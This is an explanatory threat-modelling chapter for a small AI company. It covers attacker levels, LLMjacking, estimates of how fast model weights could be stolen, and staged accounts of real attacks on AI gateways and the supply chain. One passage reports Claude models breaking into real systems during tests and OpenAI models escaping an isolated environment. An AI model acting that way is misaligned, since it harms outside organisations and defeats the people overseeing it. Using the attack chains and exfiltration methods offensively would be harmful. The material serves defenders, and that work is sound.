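A cloud provider runs untrusted programs on its machines, and its worst case is one customer reading another's data. That loss is specific enough to model with an attack tree and serious enough to justify keeping the tree current. The provider frequently launches new services, so it can build STRIDE into the design review of each one, while the design is still easy to change. It also has the staff and logs to use ATT&CK's analytics across thousands of servers, which few of its customers could do. ATLAS matters much more to a provider that sells access to models than to one that only rents out GPUs.

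A frontier laboratory, one that builds the most capable models, can't undo the theft of its weights, so it should draw an attack tree for that theft and include its own employees and suppliers among the branches. It has reason to read ATLAS without the maturity filter, since it may well be the first target of a technique that so far exists only in papers. If it sells agents, MAESTRO will help it find attacks that pass from one layer to another. NIST's labels give it a shared vocabulary for reporting attacks on models to governments or other laboratories. It also has the resources to use PASTA, at least for the systems that hold the weights.

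Company R has four engineers and no security department. It should spend an afternoon applying STRIDE only at the trust boundaries, starting with the gateway and the workflow tool. It can then give each threat an ATT&CK identifier, or an ATLAS one where ATT&CK has nothing suitable, and leave Feasible techniques for another year. An attack tree is worth drawing for one or two losses, such as the loss of the provider keys or the weights. The company's developers can read the OWASP list for language models when they next change the contract-review application. Defence catalogues such as MITRE's D3FEND can wait until the company knows which techniques it faces. The engineers should write "ATT&CK v20, ATLAS 2026.05" at the top of the record so that whoever opens it next year knows which editions the names came from.

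## Deciding which attackers to plan for

Company R's engineers can't prepare for all 227 techniques in ATT&CK, and most people who use those techniques have no interest in a contract-review service. The engineers can shorten the list by deciding which attackers to plan for. They need to know what those attackers want (motive), what they can do with their skill, money and time (capability), and where they start (access). A technique stays on the list if at least one chosen attacker would gain from it, could carry it out and could reach a system where it works.

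The team should consider motive separately for each asset on its map, because different assets attract different attackers. Criminals who want computing power will take any GPU server they can reach, whoever owns it. Credential thieves want keys they can use or sell, so they will look for the gateway and the workflow tool. A competitor might want the weights. A state has little reason to steal them, because Company R fine-tuned a base model that anyone can download. But a state might well want the contracts, which could describe a merger months before the public hears of it.

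The more access an attacker starts with, the more steps they can skip. A stranger on the internet has to find a way in, while a customer already has a key to the gateway. A contractor may have a login to the code repository, and the landlord's staff can walk up to the servers.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

Capability is harder to judge than motive or access. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) devised a scale for it with five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop most attacks at that level of capacity.

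| Attacker level | Roughly equivalent to | Budget | Typical attackers | Some defences at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited professional skill, for several days | $1,000 | hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: standard security products, a cloud provider's own protections |
| OC2 | one capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | individual hackers, criminal groups' minor targets | SL2: industry best practice, applied everywhere |
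| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | $1 million | major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's support | $10 million | routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4: limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
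| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, for years, with skills ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5: a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and scored how feasible each would be for each level of attacker. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for attackers at OC4 or OC5. A company that plans for attackers up to OC3 can drop those eight, which still leaves 30. It has to narrow the list further mainly by considering attackers' motive and access.

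The scores also describe a single attempt against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Criminals who try the same attack on thousands of companies will sometimes succeed even if each attempt has a low score. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

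AI has also changed what an attacker can do with a given budget. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance almost never solved the harder hacking challenges they were given. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that an AI coding agent running Claude models solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Solving a practice challenge is easier than attacking a live company, whose staff may notice. Even so, someone with an OC1 budget can probably now do some of the work that needed an OC2 professional in 2024, so a cautious team would plan for attackers one level above those it expects.

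Later work has built on the levels, mostly at the top end. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants leading AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The draft concentrates on buildings and hardware that a laboratory would have to order years in advance. Under the draft, the weights stay in enclaves on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on each enclave's bandwidth would slow a theft even if every other defence failed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that uses one-way data links and that operators could start building with existing technology. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort in the United States.

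*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five attacker levels to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 ways to steal it, some as simple as a conversation or a glance at a screen. A competitor who wants to learn how Company R fine-tunes its model might therefore find it easier to hire one of the company's engineers than to break into a server.

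Company R does not need SL5, but it can use the SL1 and SL2 measures as a checklist and then choose additional measures from SL3. RAND recommends putting one level properly in place before spending money on the next. It does not intend the levels as a compliance standard.

### Criminals who resell access to models

RAND's levels are about stealing weights, but many criminals only want to use a model or sell access to it. The most detailed account of this trade, known as LLMjacking, is *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security. It describes Pillar's honeypot, which imitated badly configured AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Some of the sessions came from an operation that found, checked and sold access to other people's models.

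The operation used Shodan, Censys and scanners spread across many machines to find model servers that anyone could use without a login. On average, a machine linked to the sellers visited them 2 to 8 hours after the public scanning. It tried the kind of placeholder keys that developers use in testing and forget to remove, listed the available models and assessed the quality of their answers.

The sellers then offered access through a website that looked like an ordinary AI gateway, with models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the usual price. They advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. They could undercut any honest reseller because they paid nothing for the models.

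Cohen and Fogel match what they saw to seven ATLAS techniques. Three are ways of manipulating a model through its prompts. The other four are scanning for servers, exploiting an internet-facing application, using the model's interface and running up the owner's costs. A company that plans for these criminals can start with those seven techniques and with whatever it has left open to the internet. Cohen and Fogel think requiring a login would be enough to stop opportunistic attacks of this type. These attackers look for servers like Company R's open test server. The damage can go beyond the owner's bill, since Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who used hijacked AI servers to attack other companies.

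The Pillar study has several weaknesses as evidence:

- **Mixed traffic.** By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol, and Pillar found no confirmed link between the two. Cohen and Fogel do not say how many of the 35,000 sessions came from the resellers.
- **Inconsistent figures.** They give an average of 972 attacks a day, which over 40 days would make almost 39,000. The total of 35,000 fits 36 days.
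- **No victims.** A honeypot can't show how often attackers succeed against real companies or how much those companies lose.
- **A commercial interest.** Pillar sells a product that finds exposed AI servers, and its blog post about the operation ends with an advertisement for it.

These problems cast more doubt on the size of the trade than on its existence. Google's threat researchers have also reported that the trade exists. The study gives Company R good reason to expect such visitors within hours of exposing a server, but the company can't use it to estimate how much they would cost.

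### How long it takes to steal a model

A thief who wants Company R's weights has to move 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits. The time is the size divided by the speed of the connection. At 100 megabits per second, it is

1,120,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours.

At 100 megabits per second, the theft takes about three hours, so the thief could finish overnight on an ordinary office connection. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 13 days. The slower theft is harder to spot in the traffic but gives the company almost two weeks to notice it.

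Those two weeks help the defender only if someone is watching. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If Company R has a 5% chance of detecting the thief each day, the 13-day theft succeeds about 51% of the time and the 3.1-hour theft about 99% of the time. If nobody checks outgoing traffic, *p* may be close to zero, which would make the slow theft almost as likely to succeed as the fast one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out how much easier a faster transfer is to notice.

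The thief can also compress the weights before sending them out. Companies compress models in ways that keep them quick to run, but a thief can accept a file that needs days of repair afterwards. Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens (pieces of text). Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At the same compression ratio, Company R's model would shrink to 10 GB and take about 22 hours to send at 1 megabit per second. With a 5% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success would rise from 51% to 95%.

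That result may not carry over to a model of Company R's size. When the researchers compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to about 1.5 bits each, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they used much less data to repair it. They also compressed a model with 70 billion parameters to 0.1 bits each with little change in the parameter values, but they did not fully test how well it still worked. Company R should treat 13 days as an upper estimate at 1 megabit per second and should not assume that a thief could manage the most extreme compression.

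A limit on outgoing data changes the calculation more than anything else. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, however they got in. Suppose Company R sends 20,000 answers a day at 5 kilobytes each, or 100 MB, and limits its GPU servers to sending that much data a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 1,400 days to steal the full model, or about 100 days to steal the 10 GB version. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and how much they would burden legitimate users. The limits are easier to apply to a service that sends only text.

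Brown and colleagues estimate how long a thief who controls 200,000 accounts on a much larger service would need to steal a 1.8-trillion-parameter model by hiding pieces of it in the answers. With text alone, the theft would take about 16 years, or six months with 32-fold compression. If each user also received one image a day, the theft of the compressed model would take under four days.

These calculations assume that the weights leave through the GPU servers' network connection. A thief with the forgotten storage key from Company R's test server could download them directly from cloud storage, bypassing any limit on the GPU servers. The smaller copy on the test server is 35 GB, which would take 47 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. A thief could also download the public base model and steal only the changes Company R made to it, which may take up much less space.

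Because Company R rents its servers, some attack routes bypass its own software. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes attacks from another customer on the same management network, from another customer's GPU on a shared high-speed connection, and from someone who attaches a device inside the server. A competitor might not need the weights, since it could send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers. Brown and colleagues note that such copies usually perform much worse than the original.

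### Insiders and AI agents

An insider already has the access that other attackers have to work for. RAND puts insiders at OC3 alongside major criminal groups because defending against either costs about the same, even though a disgruntled employee has far less than a million dollars. The measures in SL2 do not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At Company R, any of the four engineers could copy the weights to a portable drive, and the network calculations would not apply.

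Some insiders do harm without meaning to. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were particularly concerned about employees who accidentally reveal confidential information in casual conversation or a conference talk. A team that considers only people with a motive will overlook both these employees and AI agents, which are programs in which a model uses tools and credentials to carry out a task.

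In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. They did not try to hide what they did, and they had no goal beyond the exercise. The models were running without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation can fail too, and according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI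 disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as a kind of insider threat, although their first draft has no defences specific to such models. Company R could sensibly do the same. If one of its engineers uses a coding agent that runs with the engineer's own cloud login, the threat model should list the agent as a separate account holder and record everything the login gives access to, including systems outside the company. The agent's access matters more than its motive, because it could delete a storage folder while trying to free space.

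### Company R's shortlist

Company R expects mostly OC1 and OC2 attackers, so it plans for resellers, credential thieves and competitors up to OC3, as well as insiders and agents. It then checks each technique against those attackers.

| Technique | What it takes | Who might use it against Company R | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model server that has no login | an internet connection | resellers | yes |
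| Read the provider keys from the gateway's configuration file | a flaw in the gateway | credential thieves, resellers | yes |
| Copy the weights from cloud storage | a storage key | insiders, competitors | yes |
| Delete or change data with a valid login | a login with too many permissions | insiders, agents | yes |
| Put malicious code in a public library | weeks of work, but no access to Company R | credential thieves | yes |
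| Attach a device inside a rented server | entry to the landlord's building and specialist skill | states, the landlord's staff | no |
| Pick up signals that leak from the hardware | specialist equipment close to the servers | states | no |

Company R keeps the malicious library on its list even though few attackers would spend weeks on Company R alone. One popular package can reach thousands of companies, so the attacker doesn't need to have heard of Company R. The company takes the device inside the server off the list because it can't inspect the building and none of the attackers it plans for is likely to make that much effort. It keeps the landlord's staff on the map as an unverified assumption.

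The engineers keep the rejected techniques in a separate list, with the reason for rejecting each one and a condition for reconsidering it. They will reconsider the two that need a state's resources if the company gains a customer whose contracts a foreign government would want to read, such as a law firm that works for defence suppliers. The sales team would hear about such a customer first, so the engineers have recorded in the list that the head of sales must tell them.

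## Matching techniques to gateways, inference servers and workflow tools

Company R's engineers came up with the five techniques on their shortlist mostly from memory, so the list probably has gaps. To fill them, they can check each component on their map against the catalogues, one at a time. They start with the serving layer, the systems that answer customers' requests or supply the documents for the answers. At Company R these are the gateway, the inference servers, the retrieval database and the workflow tool.

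### The matching procedure

For each component, the engineers do the following:

1. Write down what an attacker would gain by controlling it.
2. Filter the catalogues by platform.
3. Go through the tactics in order, from entry to impact.
4. Keep a technique only if its precondition (whatever must be true before anyone can use it) appears on the map.
5. Record the evidence that attackers use it.
6. Join the remaining techniques into attack paths.

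The list of what an attacker would gain shows where attack paths could end. An attacker who controls Company R's gateway gains two provider keys, 30 days of prompts and a machine that can run other programs. A team that lists only the keys will not look for an attacker who wants to use the machine.

The platform filter is the easiest part to get wrong. Although the gateway runs in a container, ATT&CK's Containers platform isn't enough on its own, because in August 2026 MITRE's matrix for containers had only ten of the 15 tactics, with no columns for collecting data, communicating with the attacker's servers or sending data out. Adding the Linux platform restores those columns but still leaves out LLMjacking, which MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) covers under a sub-technique called Cloud Service Hijacking. That sub-technique's only platform is SaaS (software that a supplier hosts), because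 the thief uses the victim's account with a provider and not the victim's machine.

The engineers should therefore filter techniques by the platforms a component holds keys to as well as the ones it runs on. For the gateway, these are Containers, Linux and SaaS. Attacks often cross between platforms. According to Microsoft, when the Center for Threat-Informed Defense adapted Microsoft's list of Kubernetes threats for ATT&CK, it treated some kinds of movement as pivots from one platform's matrix to another, such as from containers to the cloud.

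The engineers then check the preconditions of the remaining techniques, which rules out most of them. The containers matrix has three techniques for gaining entry: Exploit Public-Facing Application, Valid Accounts and External Remote Services. The first two apply to the gateway because it accepts requests from the internet, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in it, and because customers hold keys that an attacker could steal. External Remote Services covers remote access and management services that outsiders can reach. The gateway's management pages don't respond when an engineer tries them from a phone hotspot, so the engineers drop that technique for the gateway. If they don't know whether a precondition holds, they keep the technique and mark it "unverified" until someone checks.

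Company R uses three grades of evidence. "Own" means the engineers found traces on their own systems. "Similar" means someone has published an account of a real attack on the same kind of component. "Inferred" means the technique follows from the design, but the engineers know of no such attack. Published accounts often mix what investigators saw with what they concluded, so the record should separate the two.

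To build a path, the engineers keep a running list of what the attacker has. A technique can come next only if everything it requires is already on the list, and the engineers then add whatever the attacker gains from it. A path is complete when the list includes one of the gains from step 1.

### The attack on a LiteLLM gateway

In August 2026 Microsoft described attacks on three AI systems running open-source software: a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow retrieval platform and a Kestra workflow tool. The account is unusually detailed because Microsoft had records of the programs that ran on each machine. Three cases can't show how common such attacks are. Microsoft also sells the security product it recommends for catching them.

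Two published flaws could together have let someone without an account run commands on the machine hosting the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM can connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, and it has an interface for testing those connections. CVE-2026-42271 (a CVE number publicly identifies a software flaw) lets a logged-in user run commands on the host through that interface. CVE-2026-48710 is a flaw in how Starlette, a Python web framework, checks the host name in a request. In some configurations it weakens the login check, so someone without an account can reach the test interface.

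Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker likely got in through the exposed gateway. It calls the activity consistent with the two flaws, which is weaker than concluding that the attacker used them. The best evidence for the way in is that the attacker's commands started from the gateway's own process and not from some other program on the machine. In ATT&CK the technique is Exploit Public-Facing Application whichever flaw it was. (A poisoned LiteLLM package that attackers published is a separate matter, a supply chain attack.)

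Microsoft divides what followed into six stages. In stage 1, the attacker stole keys from the running gateway, which held them in environment variables. MITRE warns in its catalogue of software weaknesses that other processes in the same context, including any that the program starts, can read such variables. The attacker's code read the gateway's variables and picked out those that looked like secrets, including keys to model providers, the gateway's master key and the login details for its database. The code had three ways of sending them out, in case one was missing or blocked. Microsoft classifies the theft as Credentials in Files, a sub-technique of Unsecured Credentials.

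In stage 2, the attacker downloaded more software. They saved one program in a temporary folder under the Python interpreter's name and launched it with arguments that made it look like an ordinary Linux service. A second download route saved files under random names. The commands that did this match the technique Command and Scripting Interpreter, and the false names match Masquerading.

In stage 3, the attacker checked whether administrator commands worked without a password, which ports were open, and whether other people's mining or remote-access software was running on the machine. Microsoft labels these checks Process Discovery, and it labels the attacker's search for the database's configuration files Software Discovery.

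In stage 4, the attacker prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency by installing mining software, gaining write access to low-level processor settings that can speed up mining, and deleting other miners' entries from the list of scheduled jobs. Microsoft labels this Resource Hijacking. This kind of mining uses ordinary processors, so a gateway without a GPU is still worth taking over, and a company that monitors only its GPUs would not notice the mining.

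In stage 5, a short Python program used the login details from stage 1 to connect to the gateway's database, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, and copied two tables. One described the models behind the gateway and could include the providers' keys. The other held virtual keys, which the gateway issues to its users so that they never need the providers' keys. The data left in small encoded pieces. The attacker didn't have to break into the database because the gateway had permission to read it. Microsoft also classifies the theft from the model table under Credentials in Files.

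In stage 6, the attacker set up ways to get back in. They added their own key to a service account so they could log in over SSH, the standard protocol for remote access to Linux servers. They also scheduled jobs, hid files, and marked some files as unchangeable to make them harder to delete. The main techniques are SSH Authorized Keys, Cron (the Linux job scheduler), Hidden Files and Directories, and a change to file permissions. Regular messages to the attacker's servers fall under Application Layer Protocol. Fixing the flaw in LiteLLM would not have removed this attacker, because the SSH login did not depend on the gateway.

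### The attacks on RAGFlow and Kestra

RAGFlow processes documents for retrieval and stores the settings for each customer's models. The first sign of trouble was a request its server sent to an address supplied by an attacker. An attacker can learn from such a request that the server will fetch whatever they ask for, a weakness known as server-side request forgery. Several days later, someone ran code in the same service. Investigating the first event could have given a company days to prevent the second.

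Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker likely entered through the exposed RAGFlow application, but low confidence about which flaw they used, if any. All the candidates would have run inside the same process, so the records from the machine couldn't tell them apart. The candidates are:

- CVE-2026-45312 and CVE-2026-28797, with which a logged-in user can run code through RAGFlow's text templates.
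- CVE-2026-24770, with which an attacker can overwrite files through a document parser.
- CVE-2025-68700, a way out of the sandbox that is meant to contain users' code.

Another flaw, CVE-2025-69286, might have helped the attacker get an account first.

Once inside, the attacker added hidden code to RAGFlow and altered its startup files so that the code would load with the service. When anyone later entered a provider's key in the settings, the code would copy the key, the model's name and related address details and send them out. A customer who replaced a stolen key would therefore have given the attacker the new one. The code also suppressed its own errors, so the settings page would keep working even if the copying failed.

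The change could survive a container restart if the altered files remained, but not if the scheduler replaced the container with a fresh copy. Microsoft saw no mining software or interactive session in this case.

Kestra is a different kind of target because it is designed to run other people's instructions. CVE-2026-49869 is a critical flaw that lets an attacker bypass Kestra's login and then define a workflow that runs shell commands, without needing another flaw. In its case study, Microsoft says with high confidence that the attacker likely got in this way, but the summary table in the same report lists the flaw only as relevant context. A threat model should use the more cautious version, at least until someone publishes more evidence.

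The compromised Kestra system had access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control a machine's containers. The attacker used it to list the other containers and read their environment variables, which can hold cloud keys and database passwords. They then downloaded mining software from a public source, renamed it and ran it in the background. A later workflow collected more data and saved it in Kestra's key-value store, which left fewer separate files for investigators to find.

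All the examples in Microsoft's table of ATT&CK techniques come from the LiteLLM case, so teams have to map the Kestra and RAGFlow cases themselves. For Kestra, the closest matches are Command and Scripting Interpreter for the workflows, Container API for the secrets and Resource Hijacking for the mining. RAGFlow is harder to map, but two techniques roughly fit: Compromise Host Software Binary for the altered application and Input Capture for the theft of keys as people enter them.

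### What the attacks had in common

| System | Likely way in | Microsoft's confidence | Credentials at risk | Lasting access | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | the exposed gateway, perhaps through two flaws together | high for the gateway; the flaws are "consistent" with the activity | provider keys, master key, virtual keys, database login | SSH key, scheduled jobs | yes |
| RAGFlow | the exposed application | high for the application; low for any particular flaw | provider keys entered after the break-in | altered startup files, SSH key in the container | none seen |
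| Kestra | a login bypass, then a malicious workflow | high in the case study; more cautious in the summary | other containers' secrets | a miner that kept running after the session ended | yes |

Microsoft concludes that the attackers stole credentials, kept lasting access and made money from computing power across the cases, but the details it gives fully support this only for credential theft. The RAGFlow case involved no miner. At Kestra, the evidence for lasting access is mainly that the miner kept running after the attacker's session closed, and a reboot would probably have stopped it. An SSH key on a host gives an attacker much more durable access than that.

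The entry methods had less in common. The LiteLLM attacker probably misused a test feature, the Kestra attacker used the product's main function, and nobody knows exactly how the RAGFlow attacker ran code. Protecting against only the two LiteLLM flaws would not have helped a company secure its workflow tool. But all three systems were open to the internet, and each held secrets or could reach them. Company R can check every component on its map for both conditions without knowing which flaw will come next.

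Microsoft refers to a campaign and lists one internet address that scanned several AI systems, but it names no attacker, so the three cases may be the work of one group or several. This matters for the evidence column because three attacks by one group are weaker evidence of a general trend than three by separate groups.

### Mapping the same attack in ATT&CK and ATLAS

Two competent teams could map the LiteLLM attack differently, and the theft of keys in stage 1 is the best example. Microsoft's choice, Credentials in Files, is defensible because the attacker read a process's environment variables through a file that Linux provides, although that file isn't stored on disk. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) also provides a precedent by listing Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that collected keys from the Node.js environment, as an example of the sub-technique.

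The main alternative is Proc Filesystem, named after the part of Linux where these files appear. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020) introduces it broadly enough that it could cover environment variables, but the details and examples are about searching a process's memory. A cautious team could use Unsecured Credentials, the parent technique of Credentials in Files, which MITRE defines broadly enough to include many kinds of storage. Credentials in Files seems the best of the three because of the Shai-Hulud example.

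The choice of label affects detection more than the wording of a report. MITRE's container analytic for Credentials in Files covers access to mounted secrets and configuration folders, and its analytic for Proc Filesystem covers access to process memory. Neither, as written, would catch a program that reads environment variables, so a team could pick either label, switch on the matching check and still miss the attack. Microsoft's search looks for that behaviour directly. Company R's gateway keeps its keys in a configuration file, so MITRE's container analytic for Credentials in Files suits it better than it would have suited the LiteLLM gateway.

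Microsoft's table was also slightly out of date when it appeared, because it uses the Defense Evasion tactic, which MITRE had split in April. Rees lists Masquerading and hidden files under Stealth in version 20, and changes to file permissions under Defense Impairment. The table below maps the attack again using version 20's terms.

| Stage | Microsoft's label | ATT&CK v20 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
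| Entry | Exploit Public-Facing Application | the same | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| 1. Keys from the running gateway | Credentials in Files | the same, with a note that the standard analytics need extending | Unsecured Credentials |
| 2. More software | Command and Scripting Interpreter; Masquerading | the same, plus Ingress Tool Transfer for the downloads | Command and Scripting Interpreter |
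| 3. A look around | Process Discovery; Software Discovery | the same | use ATT&CK's |
| 4. Mining | Resource Hijacking | Compute Hijacking, a sub-technique of it | use ATT&CK's |
| 5. The database | Credentials in Files | Databases, a sub-technique of Data from Information Repositories | Unsecured Credentials |
| 6. Staying | SSH Authorized Keys; Cron; hidden files; file permissions | the same, under Persistence, Stealth and Defense Impairment | use ATT&CK's |
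| Afterwards, if the thief uses the keys | no label | Cloud Service Hijacking | AI Model Inference API Access; Cost Harvesting |

ATT&CK's advantage is its detail. Compute Hijacking matches stage 4 more closely than its parent technique does, and MITRE's description mentions miners that shut down their competitors. Because ATT&CK labels the downloads and the database separately, a team can also see that it should check the records of both network connections and database queries. Microsoft's table has no entries under collection or exfiltration and mentions the transfer of stolen data only under command and control. A team that copied the table could conclude that it had nothing to check in those two columns.

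Microsoft uses no ATLAS techniques, which is reasonable because it describes the theft of keys but not anyone using them to query a model. ATLAS is more useful for what happens after the theft. Under its AI Model Access tactic, getting a working key counts as a separate stage of the attack, and Cost Harvesting covers the harm to whoever pays the bill. In September 2025, MITRE added a technique called Data from AI Services, with a sub-technique for retrieval databases. Reading that entry while working on the gateway would remind someone at Company R that the same intruder might go on to copy customers' contracts.

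Some ATLAS names are a weaker match than they first appear. Credentials from AI Agent Configuration does not quite fit the keys in LiteLLM's model table, because LiteLLM's settings described models and a gateway can run without any agents. The name would fit a workflow tool in which an agent has its own stored logins.

A mapping should also leave out techniques that the evidence doesn't support. Several of the attackers' programs had tidy structure, careful error handling and explanatory comments, which are common in AI-generated code. But Microsoft draws no conclusion about who or what wrote the code, so the mapping should not include ATT&CK's sub-technique for attackers who obtain AI tools.

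### Company R's serving layer

The engineers now apply the procedure to their own systems. An attacker could follow the familiar chain on the gateway by exploiting a software flaw, stealing the provider keys and running up a large bill. Exploiting the flaw would be enough to read the prompts in the gateway's log. The engineers also learn from the RAGFlow case that if an intruder alters the gateway's software, replacing the keys won't help until someone rebuilds the gateway from a clean copy.

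An attacker can get into the workflow tool without exploiting a software flaw. The tool is not open to the internet, so an attacker couldn't enter as the Kestra attacker probably did, but every employee has a login. Someone who steals one can create a workflow, run code in it and use the credentials stored for mail, file storage and the customer database. A thief who wants contracts may find it easier to steal one employee's password than to discover a new flaw in the gateway, which had worried the engineers more because strangers can reach it.

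The team doesn't know whether the workflow tool's container can control other containers, as Kestra's could. The person who set it up has left, and nobody has opened the settings file for a year. The team therefore lists the technique in the table as unverified.

None of Microsoft's cases involved an inference server, but MITRE cites ShadowRay, a campaign in which attackers took over machines running Ray and mined cryptocurrency on their GPUs. Ray is a framework that spreads AI jobs across many servers. Company R's production inference servers accept connections only from the gateway and the scheduler, so an attacker has to control one of those first. The test server has no such protection, so strangers could take its 35 GB copy without exploiting anything.

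The forgotten storage key on the test server could give an attacker the full weights, but Ollama's normal functions give access to models and not to other files on the machine. To get the key, the attacker would also need a flaw that lets them read files or run commands. The engineers record this missing step and keep the attack path, because a single new flaw in Ollama would complete it.

The retrieval database raises a problem particular to Company R's business. Its customers upload contracts that the other side's lawyers may have written, and one of those lawyers could use a contract for indirect prompt injection. Company R's contract-review application can't run commands or send messages, so the likely result is a review that overlooks an unfavourable clause. That could cost a law firm that relies on the review more than a stolen provider key would.

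| Component | Technique | Precondition on the map | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Exploit Public-Facing Application | customers reach it over the internet | similar: LiteLLM | the attacker runs code as the gateway |
| Gateway | Credentials in Files | the configuration file contains both provider keys | similar: LiteLLM, though its keys were in environment variables | theft of both keys |
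| Gateway | Cloud Service Hijacking | the providers accept the keys from any address | similar: the resale trade that Google and Pillar described | large bills |
| Gateway | Data from Local System | the log keeps 30 days of prompts | inferred | disclosure of contract text |
| Gateway | Input Capture | engineers enter new keys on this machine | similar: RAGFlow | theft of the replacement keys |
| Inference servers | Compute Hijacking | the attacker already controls the scheduler | similar: ShadowRay | slow or interrupted service |
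| Test server | External Remote Services | Ollama's port is open and has no login | own: two models that nobody at Company R installed | free use by strangers; theft of the 35 GB copy |
| Test server | Credentials in Files | a production storage key is on the disk; the attacker also needs a way to read files | inferred | theft of the full weights |
| Retrieval database | Databases | the contract-review application and the workflow tool can both read it | similar: LiteLLM's database | disclosure of contract text |
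| Retrieval database | Indirect Prompt Injection | outsiders write some of the contracts | inferred | misleading reviews |
| Workflow tool | Valid Accounts | every employee has a login | inferred | the attacker can create workflows |
| Workflow tool | Command and Scripting Interpreter | workflows can include code | similar: Kestra | the attacker runs code on the host |
| Workflow tool | Unsecured Credentials | the tool stores logins for three other systems | inferred | entry to mail, file storage and the customer database |
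| Workflow tool | Container API | unverified: the tool's container may be able to control others | similar: Kestra | theft of other containers' secrets |

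## Matching techniques to the supply chain, containers and GPUs

Company R's customers never send requests to the software and hardware beneath the serving layer, so an attacker usually gets there by another route, such as tampering with a library, model or container image that the company downloads, or with a machine that it rents. The engineers use the same procedure as before to match techniques to these parts, but they need a fourth grade of evidence. "Laboratory" means that researchers have made an attack work but the engineers know of no criminal who has used it. Most published attacks on GPU hardware get this grade, but attacks on software packages don't, because there were several real ones in 2026.

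### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM, the gateway software in Microsoft's case, is also a Python library that developers install 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, Python's public package index. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions there. These were the real LiteLLM with malware added, whereas the torchtriton package of 2022 had only used a familiar name.

The attackers had started five days earlier with Trivy, a popular program that checks software for known flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) says they used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to point 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub add-on at malicious code. Build systems that ran the altered scanner then leaked their credentials. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious LiteLLM releases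 to a publishing token that leaked this way.

Both versions collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud logins, database passwords and build secrets. The malware encrypted what it found, sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, and installed a program that kept fetching new commands. If it found a usable Kubernetes login, it could also start privileged containers to spread through the cluster.

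Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that Python runs every time it starts, so an unrelated Python script on the same machine could trigger the code. ATT&CK calls this technique Python Startup Hooks.

Accounts of how long the attack lasted conflict. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which fits its own figure better. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 152 minutes would bring

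1,700 × 152 = 258,400 installs,

and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs fetch whatever version is newest. In 40 minutes, all of LiteLLM's users together would normally have installed only about 68,000 copies. A company checking its records should use the longer window, or the one of more than five hours that LiteLLM itself gives to affected users.

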